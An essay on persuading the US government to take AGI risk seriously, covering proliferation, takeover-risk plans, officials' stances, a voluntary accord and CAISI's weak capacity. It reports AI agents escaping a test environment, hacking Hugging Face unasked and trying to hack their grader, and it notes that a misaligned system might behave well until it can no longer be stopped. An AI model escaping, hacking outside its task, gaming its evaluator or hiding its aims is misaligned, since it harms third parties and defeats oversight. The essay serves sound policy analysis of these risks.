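# Persuading the US Government to Act on AGI Risk and Limit the Spread of Dangerous AI Models

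## The goal and why it runs through Washington

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Several companies openly intend to build both, and the leading ones are American. Many people who fear that the attempt will end in catastrophe think the United States government has to restrain its own developers, keep dangerous models from spreading, and reach terms with China. They first want buy-in, meaning that officials are firmly convinced the risk is real, treat it as a priority, and have the expertise and legal power to act on it.

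A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply, and the largest data centres each draw about as much electricity as a power plant produces. The result is a set of weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Weights are much harder to control than a data centre, which is enormous and stays in one place, because they are a file that can be copied. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, retrain it, or remove the safeguards its developer put in.

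The feared harms are mainly of two kinds, misuse and loss of control. Misuse occurs when someone, such as a terrorist group, a criminal or a state, intentionally uses a model to cause harm. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The two call for different remedies, because a developer could lose control of a model that was never released or stolen. For policy purposes, a dangerous model is one that could cause mass harm, help build another model that could, or do either after being modified.

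Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. He ranks loss of control as the worst of five dangers and misuse by weak actors as the least. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argued that defenders will usually have more money and better AI than terrorists do. Biological weapons are a worrying exception for him, since one good pathogen might defeat any defence. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if companies keep racing as they do now, and he expects progress to come too quickly, in unfamiliar systems whose work people cannot follow. He also doubts that developers could fix the problem quickly, partly because some failures stay hidden. A capable system with the wrong aims might behave well while people could still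 shut it down, and developers cannot simply test for that.

### How dangerous capability spreads

Proliferation is the spread of dangerous models, or of the means to make them, to more states, companies or individuals. The most obvious route is to train a dangerous model from scratch, which anyone with enough chips, data and skilled staff can do. For now that takes vast resources, but chips and algorithms improve every year, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, warns that work that now needs a city-sized data centre may one day need only a university's hardware. No government could then be sure of finding every training run.

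A developer can also give its model away by making it open-weight, which means publishing the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A thief who steals a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. The imitator asks the model a great many questions and trains a new model on the answers. Any company that sells access to its model runs this risk with its ordinary customers.

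Finally, selling advanced chips to a country gives it the means to train its own AI systems, or to run ones it has copied or stolen. This route is the easiest for governments to block in advance, since a chip has a seller, a buyer and a shipping address. They usually do so with export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals.

As long as the best models and many of the best chips come from American companies, most of what is worth stealing, imitating or buying starts out within reach of American law. This is a large part of the case for focusing on Washington, but the full case depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

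### Four premises

The most secure premise is jurisdiction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, with their leadership and much of their staff in the country. A firm could hide its progress or fight in court, but a government determined to stop it can reach its executives. However, the premise holds only while American companies lead, and Washington has no authority over a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou.

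The United States has a lot of influence over the supply of AI chips but is far from controlling it. Alexander points out that only a few companies can design these chips, among them Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and that only a few can manufacture them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. He says the American and Chinese governments could easily control the supply together. Acting alone, Washington cannot give orders to Huawei or SMIC, and it needs the cooperation of allies for much of the rest of the supply. Hamamoto (2026) notes in *What Is AI 2040?* that the machines used to make the most advanced chips come from a single Dutch company.

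The third premise is that a company acting alone can slow down only by as much as its lead. If it pauses for longer, its rivals overtake it and the world gets the same technology from a less careful developer. The lead may be a matter of months, and Kokotajlo does not believe months are enough. He expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart a training run on a different design, and the delays add up. A government can impose one rule on every domestic developer at once, so that no American company loses ground to another by obeying it.

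That leaves foreign competitors, and dealing with them requires steps that only governments can take. OpenAI cannot trade away an export control, admit Chinese inspectors to a competitor's data centre, or promise China that Google will hold back. In the future Alexander describes, American officials find they have no control over events while the race continues, because their analysts keep telling them that a slowdown at home would give China the advantage. They regain control only through an agreement between the American and Chinese governments.

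Kokotajlo has come to favor a different order, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. If he is right, Washington could gain some time before anyone signed an agreement, but otherwise it would be reducing its lead over China.

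All four premises rest on the belief that AGI is near and that superintelligence would be extraordinarily powerful. Many informed people reject it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds it implausible and describes a chasm between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like him, who don't. Zvi expects superintelligence soon, but he says that anyone who doesn't should oppose a deliberate slowdown and say so. That seems right. The argument for Washington is about whom to persuade if you already hold the belief, and it gives sceptics no reason to adopt it.

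### Why a government might want control anyway

Officials can take an interest in AGI without fearing catastrophe. A machine that could invent weapons faster than people can would upset the balance of power, and national security staff watch for such shifts. They may well notice this one before elected politicians do. The government could begin without nationalising anything. A few officials could visit each leading company, ask to follow its work informally, and leave any legal threats unspoken until they thought the time was right. The government could then tighten control as AGI began to look imminent.

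The historical record gives this some support. The American government slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a great deal and the spread of missile technology somewhat, but it tried and failed to contain cryptography. Training a frontier AI model takes rare and conspicuous equipment, as making a nuclear bomb does, but the finished model is software, which can be copied as freely as an encryption program. Which precedent fits therefore depends heavily on how much compute a dangerous model needs, and that amount is falling.

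It is unclear whether this would happen in time or whether it would help. Fewer projects would mean fewer chances for a reckless release or a malicious order, and governments are often more patient than companies. But government involvement could also concentrate power or turn a contest between firms into one between nuclear-armed states. The government's motive matters a good deal, because officials who are convinced that AGI is powerful, but not that it is dangerous to whoever builds it, have a strong reason to race. People who lobby on national security grounds may therefore persuade the government to act, but in a way that increases the risk they wanted to reduce.

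### Plans A to E

The most widely used attempt to estimate the value of buy-in is *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It sorts possible futures by how much political will exists to deal with misalignment, the failure in which an AI system's aims differ from those its makers intended. The less political will there is, the less time there is for safety work before AI becomes too capable to contain.

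Plan A, which needs the most political will, relies on strong international cooperation to stretch AI development over about ten years, with heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled increase in capability. Under Plan B, there is no such cooperation, but the US government secures a lead of one to three years and devotes it to safety. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on safety, then hurriedly hands further work to AI systems. Under Plan D, the company is mostly indifferent, and a small team inside it does what it can with a little compute. Under Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort, and the most useful thing left to do is to raise political will. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. By July 2026, he had become less hopeful about Plan A and raised his estimate for it to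 about 19 percent.

Government support separates Plans A and B from the others. Without it, the time available for safety is limited to one company's lead over its competitors. Greenblatt still thought Plans C and D deserved most of the effort, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies the people who matter most. His inference is reasonable if Plans A and B are unlikely, and it is a serious objection to relying entirely on persuading the government.

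The AI Futures Project adopted the same letters. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post that most of the group's staff tentatively agreed with, Marsh also considers C or D most likely and A least likely. But he draws the opposite lesson, that the United States should spend the next two or three years trying to move to A or B. His Plan B is more aggressive than Greenblatt's summary suggests. Under it, the government builds a lead of at least a year, uses that lead for safety research done by AI systems, and sabotages projects that refuse to cooperate, including Chinese ones.

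Marsh judges Plan A far safer than that, with at least half the existential risk from an AI takeover or from people using AI to seize power. He sees no good way for a race to end. The United States could build an overwhelming advantage and impose its will on everyone else. It could hand control early to AI systems that might be misaligned. China could see either of these coming and escalate, perhaps to a world war. Or the two countries could make a deal years later, with far more chips to account for and much less trust. Plan B also makes it easier for leaders to gather power by claiming that strategy requires secrecy and exclusive access to the best models.

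In July 2026 the AI Futures Project set out its preferred future in *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a forecast, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Confusingly, it changes which plans the letters refer to. "Burn the lead", Marsh's alternative name for Plan B, is now Plan C, and Plan B is now "fight China". There is also a Plan S, an indefinite halt. The table gives estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, as Hamamoto reports them. They assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. Years are counted from the arrival of AI that can do an AI company's programming to the arrival of AI capable of a takeover. The last column shows the range of odds that five of the authors gave.

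| Plan | What happens | Years | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Odds of the plan occurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown agreed with China | about 6 | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotage of Chinese projects; wider lead spent on safety | 2 to 3 | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation without sabotage | about 1.5 | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 | 40% | 10–20% |
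| D | Race at close to full speed | about 1 | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has very little confidence in the exact figures, though he is confident that A is substantially better than B, C or D. The figures deserve no more weight than he gives them, because they are guesses by someone who already accepts the underlying view of the danger, and colleagues who share that view differ widely. His 28 percent risk of takeover under Plan A is four times what Greenblatt first gave. Estimates of the odds of Plan A occurring have also shifted, with 80,000 Hours reporting a range of 5 to 20 percent in July.

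The table suggests, however, that the value of government buy-in depends on what the government does. Of the twenty-five points between D and B, fifteen come from a leading company that spends part of its lead on safety, with no domestic regulation. Regulation adds five, and sabotage adds another five, though it carries a high risk of war. The agreement with China then adds twenty-two. On these numbers, a government that accepted the danger but responded only by trying to beat China would be little safer than one that only regulated its own companies.

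Greenblatt helped write the scenario but still thinks Plan A is unlikely. In remarks collected by Zvi, he said that pushing for something like it is worthwhile because partial or badly executed versions would also help. But every version requires a partner, and a partner will ask for proof that the United States is complying. In the scenario's accounts of Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance. Plan A therefore requires deeper buy-in than Plan B, because US officials must fear the technology enough to let a rival inspect American data centres.

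## What full commitment would require and how far the government has come

A government's commitment to addressing AI risk is easier to judge with five separate tests, because a government can pass some and fail others. Officials must believe the risk is real and rank it above competing aims. They need the expertise to judge it for themselves and the legal power to act on their conclusions. The commitment must also survive a change of president or a year in which nothing alarming happens.

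An official can believe in the risk without being certain of it. In September 2026, the journalists Sanger and Volz recalled the "1 percent doctrine" that Vice-President Dick Cheney developed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under it, the government had to act on even a remote chance that Pakistani scientists would help Al Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, because the consequences would be so terrible. By that standard, an official who put the odds of an AI catastrophe at a few percent would believe in the risk enough to act.

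The measures officials favor will depend on which catastrophe they fear. If they fear hackers and terrorists, they will want to test models before release and keep the most dangerous ones from customers who might misuse them. Neither measure helps if a developer loses control of a model before releasing it. A government that takes the risk of misuse seriously, but not the risk of losing control, can therefore work hard on AI safety without addressing the danger Kokotajlo ranks worst.

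Convincing officials that AGI is dangerous changes little if they always put another goal first. An official can fear AGI and still think that falling behind China, or a stock market crash, would be worse. Almost any measure that slows down an American developer forces officials to choose between these concerns.

Officials who fear the risk and put it first can still make bad decisions if they don't understand the technology. They would have to take the companies' word for how dangerous a model is, and a company may have a commercial reason to understate the danger of its own model or overstate that of a rival's. Marsh lists what policymakers need to understand, including how developers train models, why AI that automates AI research is the central problem, and which precautions take so long to prepare that work must start early. He thought that in 2025 only a handful of people across all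 three branches of government understood what was going on.

Experts without legal power can only advise, and a new president can revoke powers that rest on an executive order. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president broad power over industry, to make developers report regularly on certain powerful models. Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, which ended the requirement. Policies can also weaken more slowly, through neglect. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says the government published a national plan for responding to cyber incidents in 2016 and then made no substantive revision for eight years, while the threats changed dramatically.

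### What the president and his officials believe

Judged by his recent statements, Trump fails the tests of belief and priority. On 10 September 2026 a reporter asked him whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, adding that he worried about the position America would be in if it didn't win. On 29 September he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) notes that he has also called fears about AI a hoax. He openly puts beating China and protecting the economic gains ahead of the public's concerns. He sounded more concerned in July 2025, at the launch of his AI Action Plan, when he spoke of the technology's potential "for peril as well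 as for progress" and said that he wanted rules, provided they were smart.

Vice-President JD Vance's position is harder to classify. He takes misuse seriously and accepts that a careless company might cause small losses of control, but he dismisses the possibility of an AI takeover. In a mid-September interview, reported by Arvinte (2026) in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”*, he said he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life and worried far more about its slow encroachment on privacy than about killer robots. A week or so later, he told the broadcaster Steve Deace that he got "a little worried" when companies announced they had lost control of their tools, and that those companies should be held accountable (Blaze Media, *JD Vance to Steve Deace*, 2026). At the end of the month, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, he said that a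 takeover like the one in the *Terminator* films was "just not gonna happen", but he called hacking the most obvious harmful use of frontier models so far.

The officials in charge of security are also ambivalent. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that he wanted to keep the technology away from adversaries while "running at speed", and did not directly address the recent cases of models hacking other companies' networks. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined Cairncross in pushing for security to count for more when the government tests models. Yet in October Bessent called warnings of existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, according to Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

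Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became Trump's AI czar the same month. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He argues that being first would help the United States deal with the dangers, including those nobody has identified yet. That is plausible for dangers from adversaries but much less so for loss of control, because the first country to build an uncontrollable system would be the first to face that danger.

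Former officials told Sanger and Volz that people in the White House and elsewhere in the administration see a need for stronger action on safety but do not want to cross the president. Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at the government's cybersecurity agency until June, described "a fear of getting ahead of the president". These private views lead to little policy for now, but they could matter a great deal under another president or if Trump changed his mind.

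### The accord of 29 September

The administration's main response to the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 is a short voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six technology executives signed it with Trump on 29 September: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Elon Musk for xAI, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

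Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. First, companies agree to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. They also agree to make sure models do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor checks the monitoring again. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any faults.

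On paper, the terms are better than one would expect from the officials' remarks. A developer that honoured them would watch for loss of control during training, which a test just before release cannot do.

But the accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It also doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, and the audit reports go to the company's own board. Companies promise to fix the problems they find, but the four layers set no level of danger at which they must stop training or hold a model back. Microsoft's leaders and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the White House that day, but neither company is a signatory. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Biden obtained voluntary promises from a similar group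 of companies in 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the method is three years old, and the models have become far more powerful in that time.

Officials followed up on the accord on 3 December, when they met the six companies and agreed on some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. These deadlines make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, but not to tell whether an auditor is any good.

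### Who in government can judge a model

Much of the government's civilian expertise on frontier models is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that tests these models. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. This autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

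CAISI has good staff but very few of them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, describes a widespread view that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. CAISI's British counterpart, UK AISI (the AI Security Institute), has more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer puts its total staff at more than three times CAISI's. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

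Money is part of the explanation. In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, agrees that CAISI needs more money, mainly because the experts it wants can earn much more in industry. Egan and colleagues report that the best-paid job under the relevant heading in the government's fiscal 2025 budget request paid $164,000, while in November 2025 OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a role on its evaluation team. Proposals for CAISI's budget differ by a factor of five.

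| Annual funding | What the figure is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years | FedScoop |
| about $15 million | The same, plus half of a two-year federal loan | Transformer |
| $20 million | The amount in a House bill that would write CAISI into law | FedScoop |
| $59.2 million | The CNAS recommendation | Egan and colleagues |
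| $88 million | The British institute's budget for fiscal 2026 | Egan and colleagues |
| about $100 million | What Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks CAISI will need | FedScoop |

Even the CNAS figure is only about 0.05 percent of what American private investors put into AI in 2024. The sums are so small that the low budget reflects the government's priorities more than the cost.

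Decision-makers also often don't consult CAISI, a problem that a bigger budget would not solve. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take Mythos and Fable off the market. CAISI appears to have tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that its results affected the outcome, which came from a contest among advisers and business leaders with access to the president. The White House then left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, its programme for coordinating reports of software flaws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

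CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Reports linked the decision to the White House's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. In June, officials including Cairncross told the unit to stop publishing its assessments of models.

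By November, CAISI's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials said in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some observers hope this will bring CAISI more attention and money, while others worry that political pressure will alter or mute its findings. Both could easily happen. Being closer to the decisions would fix the weakness that the Mythos episode exposed, but people who answer to the White House may find it hard to bring unwelcome news. As long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened its conclusions.

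### Legal power and staying power

CAISI has no authority over anyone. Developers submit their models voluntarily, and neither they nor other agencies have to act on the results. The executive branch as a whole has more power. Its use of export controls against Anthropic showed that officials who want to stop a release can sometimes find a way, even though testing new models under the June 2026 executive order is formally voluntary. Officials have a harder time finding out what is happening inside a company months before a release, when a loss of control might begin.

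Trump's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton, might recommend a change in its report, which is due around the start of February 2027. Its charter raises the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. However, officials have said that the task force will leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk, and its work on the federal response will stay within existing legal authorities.

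Most of these steps could easily be reversed. The task force exists because the president announced it, and no statute sets out CAISI's duties, so a later administration could drop both as easily as this one dropped Biden's reporting rule. The recent burst of activity also came after a run of incidents and the public resignation of an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, who warned that the companies were racing towards systems of superhuman power. The December meeting on the accord is a mildly good sign that the government's interest will last, because the September headlines were two months old by then, but a full year without an incident would be a much harder test.

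The Pentagon's duty to study AGI is more durable, because Congress would have to change the law to cancel it. The annual defence policy act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee by April 2026 to study how AI might develop towards AGI and to propose how the military should adopt and govern it. A report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027. But the committee's remit covers military uses of AGI and rival countries' progress as well as the risks of AGI, so its members could do the job thoroughly and conclude that the United States should go faster.

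### Building capacity before deciding on restraint

Most proposals for closing these gaps focus on preparation and leave the question of restraint for later. Egan and colleagues want the government to get better at anticipating developments, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents. Their argument for speed is the most persuasive. A federal regulation typically takes two to three years from proposal to final form. Even in the 180 days that the AI Action Plan took, the length of software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled. They point out that the Action Plan has no mechanism for changing policy quickly when a model crosses a critical threshold. They propose that a standing group of security and science officials write playbooks in advance, setting out which powers the government could use against a given danger and whom to alert.

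They are more cautious about mandatory reporting. They would have officials plan now for compulsory information sharing and testing, but introduce it only if voluntary sharing proved inadequate. One possible legal basis is the section of the Defense Production Act that Biden used, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Critics said Biden had stretched the act beyond its purpose, and its key authorities had lapsed when the CNAS report appeared. A more basic problem is that a government relying on voluntary reports may not notice when a company starts leaving things out.

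CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a secure line for employees of AI companies to tell the government when their company breaks its stated commitments or threatens national security, with legal protection against retaliation. Existing whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, but much of what these employees worry about is legal. CSET also wants the National Security Agency and CAISI to look for ways to protect model weights from foreign states, and the Department of Homeland Security to lead preparations for emergencies, including a loss of control.

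All of this takes people who understand the technology, and Marsh suggests three ways of getting them quickly. Agencies could borrow staff on secondment from universities and nonprofits that keep paying most of their salaries. They could also create a reserve corps of AI specialists under another provision of the Defense Production Act, or appoint an advisory board of civilians who know AGI strategy and alignment. He thinks the White House and the Commerce Department would benefit most. In December 2025 he also warned that demanding ideological purity would lead to poor judgement, and the White House's removal of Burns four months later was an example. Marsh concedes that more talent could do harm if it made bad regulation more likely or helped the executive branch concentrate power over the industry, but he considers this a minor risk.

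Winter and Bullock make the most general argument for this approach in *Radical Optionality*. They think that transformative AI may well arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. Strict rules now could be badly designed or push development to countries with less oversight. Leaving it to the market is no better, because competing companies will spend too little on dangers that fall mostly on other people. But institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for certainty will probably act too late. Winter and Bullock would therefore build the capacity to regulate now and decide later how much of it to use. That means reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, testing, better security for weights, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They argue that taxpayers would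 bear the cost, that the burden on companies would be negligible, and that the stakes are high enough to justify paying for even a marginal improvement in the odds of a good outcome.

This position is attractive because people who disagree about the danger can support the same measures. But it assumes that the benefits probably outweigh the risks. Someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not will reject that assumption and see every month of preparation as a month of unrestrained development. Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University told Sanger and Volz that when progress is exponential, a government can only respond too early or too late, and that the chance to respond too early has passed.

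Winter and Bullock are right that expertise takes years to build, which is a good reason to start before officials are convinced. But CAISI's experience suggests that expertise also needs somebody in power who wants to use it. The United States already had a small team at CAISI able to test frontier models, and a White House that did not share the team's concerns stopped its publications and made important decisions without it.

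## Events that have changed officials' minds

The political scientist John Kingdon wrote the best-known account of how an issue becomes policy, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). It draws on his interviews in the late 1970s with officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington, mostly about health and transport. He concluded that three things have to coincide. Officials must recognise a problem, usually because a statistic gets worse, an existing programme fails or a disaster strikes. Somebody must have a workable proposal ready, and specialists often refine one for years before anyone in power wants it. The politics must also be favourable, which depends on elections, the public mood and what organised interests will tolerate. Kingdon called the moment when all three coincide a policy window, and he thought windows were rare and closed quickly.

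He also noticed that a disaster usually puts a subject on the agenda only if it confirms a worry that officials already had. People with a favourite policy tend to attach it to whichever problem comes along, so a burst of bills after an accident doesn't prove that the accident persuaded their sponsors. The model's main weakness is that one of its three ingredients will always look weak in hindsight, so it fits almost any failure and is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast.

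### A model that could hack

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them that the company decided not to sell it to the public. Anthropic gave it only to approved security partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. R&D World (2026) reports that Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used it to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In total, roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws with it.

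On 2 June, about two months later, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine certain models before release. The White House also issued a national security memorandum on AI that week. This was quick for an administration that had begun by cancelling Biden's reporting rule.

According to R&D World, the new models alarmed Washington and informed both documents. The content of the order supports this link more strongly than the timing does, since much else happened that spring. The order covers models based on their hacking ability, as measured by a classified test. It doesn't cover models for their biological ability, even though OpenAI had restricted a life-sciences model over biosecurity concerns in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos. Officials responded to the ability they had just seen demonstrated. Mythos probably gets slightly too much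 credit, though, because OpenAI also limited a hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved partners that April.

All three of Kingdon's conditions were in place. The problem was easy to verify because testers can check whether a software flaw works, and officials could worry about a hospital's computers without a theory of how AI systems think. The proposal was ready, since CAISI was already testing models that developers volunteered. The politics were easy because a voluntary scheme needed no vote in Congress and companies had little reason to fight it. Having Microsoft, Apple and Google among the partners probably also helped, because it meant that some of the country's most influential companies had seen the evidence for themselves.

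### An accident that hurt nobody

The next event was much closer to what people who fear loss of control had warned about. In the second half of July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and broken into another company's internal system, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The victim was Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, had worked together on the attack. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task, and they also tried to hack the system grading them.

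Some people worried about AGI had hoped for years that a "warning shot" would come before a catastrophe, and wanted governments to be ready to act on it. State legislators used the same phrase on 3 September in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They argued that much of the country's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers cannot reliably stop models from going rogue.

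Washington responded more slowly. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI that a subcommittee he chairs was investigating the breach, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to the company for information. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* dates both letters to the second week of September, about seven weeks after the disclosure and the same week an Anthropic engineer publicly resigned. Sanger and Volz report that until early that month, many lawmakers had thought about AI only in terms of voters' dislike of data centres.

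The breach alone therefore seems to have done little to change federal officials' minds. As Amodei points out, it was easy to dismiss because no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. It could also pass for an ordinary hack or one company's carelessness.

The breach had a much larger effect on people who already worked on AI. The blogger Zvi had thought it was too early to force companies to slow down, but after the breach he wrote that OpenAI might need to halt work until it had fixed severe problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said within days that developers might have to pace themselves so that society could adapt. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, later gave the breach as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown. These people then took the argument to politicians, so much of the breach's influence on Washington was indirect.

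### The letter from AI company staff

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately explains that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Sanger and Volz overstate the request when they describe the statement as a call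 by more than 1,300 computer scientists for the industry to slow down and the government to step in.

Zvi counted 1,224 signatures soon after publication, a little under half of them from Anthropic. One rough tally, using company sizes from LinkedIn, estimated that about 10 percent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google. Senior people were far more likely to sign than these figures suggest. Those who did included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and several of Anthropic's co-founders. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

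The organisers got so many signatures by being vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would take it to mean models that break out of test environments, while signers meant machines that could replace the human species. Zvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought the signatures justified it. He may be right about the signatures, but an official who took the letter at face value would not have learned how frightened some signers were.

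It also failed one of Kingdon's tests, since the signers themselves said that the tools for pacing AI did not exist. Even an official they had completely convinced would have had a research programme to fund but no rule to adopt. Six weeks later, Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive response in Washington.

### One engineer's resignation

Congress reacted much faster to Jacob Coxon. He was 27 and had trained models for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. On 8 September he resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, two researchers still at Anthropic, publicly confirmed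 that developers believed this.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists proposals ranging from a special session on AI, suggested by Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna, to a ban on superintelligence, suggested by Senator Bernie Sanders. Representative Ro Khanna of California wanted a new regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland called for urgent talks with China on testing and guardrails.

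Several of these ideas predated the panic. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, already had a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. The week before Coxon resigned, Lieu and a colleague had met the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to discuss a select committee on AI. Coxon gave these politicians an audience for ideas they already had, much as Kingdon would have expected.

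One engineer did more to change officials' minds than his thousand or so former colleagues, for three reasons. He described the danger in words nobody could misunderstand. He gave up his shares in Anthropic to say it, which made it harder to accuse him of advertising. And he spoke eight weeks before an election, when members of Congress were looking for things to say about AI. It is hard to know which of these mattered most.

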